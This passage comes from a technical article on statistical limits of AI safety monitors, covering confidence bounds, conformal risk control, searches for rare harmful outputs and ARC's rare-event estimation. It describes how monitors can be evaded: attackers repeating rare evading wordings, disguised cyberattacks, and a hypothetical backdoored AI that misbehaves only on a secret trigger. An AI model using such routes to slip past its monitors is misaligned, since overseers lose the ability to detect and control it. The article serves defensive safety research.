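where n is the number of samples and 1 − α is the confidence level. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.005^(1/1000), or 0.53%. This is the earlier calculation for misses with α/2 in place of 5%, because the interval has two ends. A tester who needs only an upper limit can use all of α, which gives 0.46%.

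Lowering the limit on the rate of harmful answers to below one in a million takes about 5.3 million samples with no harmful answers. If a person spends one minute labelling each sample, that is about 44 years of full-time work. At 10 million runs a day, a rate of one in a million would still allow ten harmful answers a day.

Putting an upper limit on a monitor's miss rate is harder, because only dangerous cases count. A tester needs 528 dangerous cases without a miss to show, with the same interval, that the rate is below 1%. If one run in 100,000 is dangerous, finding that many takes about 53 million ordinary runs. Testers usually write dangerous examples themselves instead, so the limit applies only to the kinds of danger they thought of.

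Repeated testing also weakens the result. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a model, each with a true harm rate of 0.53%. Each version has a 0.5% chance of producing 1,000 harmless answers, but the chance that at least one version does so is about 39%. If the developer releases that version and reports only its test, the stated confidence is too high.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that statistical guarantees are the realistic goal for systems such as self-driving cars. Verifiers can handle only small networks or changes to a few inputs, they say, and people find failures in neural networks too easily to expect a perfect one. They define a network's failure rate as

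Σ O(x), summed over every input x on which the network is wrong,

where O(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. The same network can therefore have a very low failure rate in one setting and a high one in another.

### When the inputs change

Let P be the distribution of inputs in the test and Q the distribution in use. If no input is more than r times as likely under Q as under P, then

failure rate under Q ≤ r × failure rate under P.

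If the limit under P is 0.53%, the limit under Q is 5.3% when r is 10 and 100% when r is 190. A limit of 100% rules nothing out, and a new group of users could easily make some requests 190 times as common.

An attacker can make r far larger, because the statistical limit holds only for inputs drawn from P and an attacker can choose inputs differently. Suppose a wording that gets past the monitor makes up one in a billion inputs drawn from P. A tester who draws 5.3 million samples will almost certainly never see it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time, and the monitor will miss 100% of those attacks.

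### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold so that the expected miss rate stays below a target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, state it for any loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ be the level of caution, Lᵢ(λ) the loss on the i-th of n labelled examples, and B the largest possible loss. The designer picks the smallest λ for which

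(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is now the target. The extra B treats the next, unseen case as if it had the worst possible loss.

For a monitor, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. With 999 dangerous examples and a target of 1%, the designer can accept nine misses, since (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. If the next dangerous case resembles the examples, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000, so the chance that it is among the ten lowest is 1%. For a target of 0.01%, even zero misses would give 1/1,000, or 0.1%, which is above the target. The method then uses its most cautious setting, which raises an alarm on every run.

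The guarantee is an average over both the choice of examples and the next case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. With 999 examples and a target of 1%, about 46% of random sets of examples would lead to a true miss rate above 1%, and about 5% would lead to one above 1.6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, with a target of missing 10% of each growth's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean was 9.87% and the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the target. The rule Gao used to set thresholds for false alarms instead limits the rate with a stated confidence, but it requires more caution.

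The method also depends on three assumptions:

- The examples and the next case must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that real data may violate this, and an attacker will violate it on purpose.
- The examples must be independent of the data used to train the model, as *ReCIRC* (2026) specifies. A designer therefore can't reuse a probe's training examples.
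- More caution must never increase the loss. Lowering a threshold can't make a monitor miss more cases. But if people review the alarms, more alarms may make them careless, and the whole system may then miss more.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the last assumption fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the method still works if the designer chooses from a limited set of thresholds and has enough examples for the size of that set.

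### Proving that a model can do harm

Random sampling rarely finds a harmful answer that occurs once in a million runs. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for such answers directly. For a fixed prompt, they want to know the probability p that the model's answer is harmful. An oracle, which can be a program or a person, labels each partial answer. Once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation of it also counts as harmful.

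The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The search works as follows:

1. The researchers take 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers from a model without safety restrictions. At each layer, they subtract the average activations for the harmless answers from those for the harmful ones. This gives a direction associated with harm.
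2. The program scores each partial answer by its probability and by how closely its activations match that direction.
3. It extends the highest-scoring partial answer with each of the K most likely next tokens.
4. When the oracle labels a partial answer harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops extending it.

Halfway through the budget, the program switches to completing the most promising answers with the likeliest token at each step.

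The total is a sound lower bound on p because the harmful branches don't overlap and any the program missed would only add to the total. A poor direction makes the search less productive, but the bound still holds.

Nazeri and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-4 and two Llama models and gave each method a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. The table shows the results when the models sampled from their 20 most likely tokens at temperature 1.0, the most random setting tested.

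| Model | Request | 95% interval from random sampling | Lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | ingredients of an explosive, for authorised use | 0 to 28.4% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ingredients of an explosive | 0 to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | software for breaking into Wi-Fi | 0 to 9.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ways to rob a bank | 0 to 11.9% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ingredients of an explosive | 0 to 6.8% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
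| Llama 3.1 8B | ways to rob a bank | 0.06% to 13.1% | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | software for breaking into Wi-Fi | 2.7% to 23.5% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first five rows, random sampling found no harmful answer, so its lower limit was zero. In the last two, it found some, and its lower limits were far better than the search's. In the last row, the sampling limit was nearly 50 trillion times as high as the search limit, although the sampling limit holds only with a stated confidence.

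The size of the bound matters more than whether it is above zero, because softmax gives every token some probability, and a model that can choose any token can produce almost any text. If people sent the second prompt 10 million times a day, the bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷ would guarantee at least about four harmful answers a day on average. At the same volume, the bound for Phi-4 guarantees only one in about 9,000 years, though the true rate may be much higher. The search also found an unlikely opening token, "IAA", after which Phi-4 named a listed chemical.

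For most prompts, the oracle only checked for words on a short list, so it would also count a refusal as harmful if the refusal contained one of them.

A lower bound can prove that a model is too dangerous but never that it is safe. If the operator tolerates a rate of 10⁻⁸ harmful answers for a prompt and the search proves a rate of at least 4 × 10⁻⁷, the model fails. If the search finds nothing, as happened with Phi-4 at the lowest temperature, the true rate could still be anything up to the limit from random sampling. To get an upper bound that holds with certainty, the search must also add up the probabilities of harmless answers, as BEAVER does, and treat everything unexplored as harmful.

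### Estimates without a bound

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour even when nobody can prove a useful limit on it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds once in a million runs, and the model's structure suggests that they are independent. The estimated probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three rates separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

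Short proofs about trained networks have to assume the worst case for every small irregularity in the weights. A heuristic argument, ARC's term for reasoning that may use unproved assumptions, can treat the irregularities as random. Developers could then train a model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, even if testing had never produced one.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network, some method can use a short explanation of the network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The method must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the starting estimate is zero and the network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Random sampling would estimate an average of 1, while a method of ARC's kind would estimate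 100/2ⁿ until someone supplied a structural reason for the pattern.

The results so far are mixed. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) studied how to estimate the chance that a language model's next token is one particular rare token. ARC's method based on independence did worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs likely to produce the token and then corrects the estimate for this bias.

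In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) had more success with simple networks with random weights. Their method starts with the distribution of inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes the activations' averages, their correlations and finer features of their distribution, without running any inputs through the network. For networks with 256 activations per layer, the best versions beat random sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

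The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, its typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million. A random sample of that size would usually contain no such event. But the theorem behind the method limits only the average error over many random networks, so the estimate for any one network could be badly wrong. Trained networks are harder, because training gives the weights structure that random weights lack. The announcement of a contest that ARC organised with AIcrowd calls the task "remarkably hard".

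A former ARC researcher doubts that the approach will become useful. *Low Probability Estimation* describes a hypothetical AI that misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². But unkind prompts may well be untrue too, and if the three properties always occurred together, the probability would be 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on the prompts people write, so studying the model may not reveal it.

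*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes learning the distribution of inputs from samples. It argues that nothing has shaped ordinary inputs to fool a model's developers, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. Learning from samples doesn't help against attackers, who choose their inputs to fool the system, so ARC's plan also includes searching for input distributions on which the estimated risk is high.

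That search may still miss a deliberate trigger. The former researcher repeats an example from ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular very large number. Any input distribution that people build without knowing the factors will almost never produce them, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of bad behavior would be close to zero.

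The ARC overview acknowledges that the organisation doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use a network's structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Even if the research succeeds, an estimate can be too low without warning. Such estimates could help developers compare models or train safer ones, but they can't show that a check never misses a dangerous case.

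### How to judge a claimed guarantee

Anyone who has to judge a claim that a check never misses can ask six questions:

1. **What exactly counts as dangerous?** The answer should be a formula or a named labeller. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a language model supplied the labels, and the evaluation left out pieces of text without one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) warns of blind spots if developers overlook a risk when they decide what to monitor.
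2. **Which inputs does the guarantee cover?** It may cover all inputs, those near a given input, or only a tested distribution. The reader should also ask what the monitor does with inputs outside the domain.
3. **Which arithmetic does it assume?** A proof for exact numbers needs a margin for rounding. A measured threshold needs testing with the precision, hardware and batch sizes of the deployed system.
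4. **Which software has to be correct?** This includes the verifier, any model that supplies labels and the code that reads the activations. A proof that a small separate program can check requires less trust.
5. **How many false alarms does it raise on ordinary traffic?** The rate should be per request or per task, whichever the operator has to deal with.
6. **What happens after an alarm?** The response has to be safe, and it has to come in time.

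Gao distinguishes three levels of claim about monitors that read activations. The weakest is that the activations contain the relevant information. A stronger claim is that a monitor reading them does better than one that reads only the text, and the strongest is that a particular threshold works as an alarm. Of the four sets of monitors Gao studied, two supported only the weakest claim, two supported the middle one, and none supported the strongest.

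The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks illustrates the six questions. Its specification is a set of labelled examples, so a verifier has no formula to prove. Its measured miss rate depends heavily on the kind of attack and is highest for disguised attacks, which attackers can choose to use. Rounding could change verdicts near the threshold. Since there is no proof for a program to check, the reader has to trust the labels, the test data and the code that reads the activations.

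The probe raises far more false alarms on harmless questions about security than on ordinary requests. If 5% of harmless requests concern security, the probe's overall false-alarm rate is about 1%. At 10 million requests a day, that is about 100,000 false alarms a day.

Sending the alarms to a second model would reduce that number but add misses. If the second model were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the system acted only when both raised an alarm, it would miss between 42% and 63% of disguised attacks. An operator can reasonably use this probe as a detector with known error rates, but its evaluation doesn't support the claim that it never misses.
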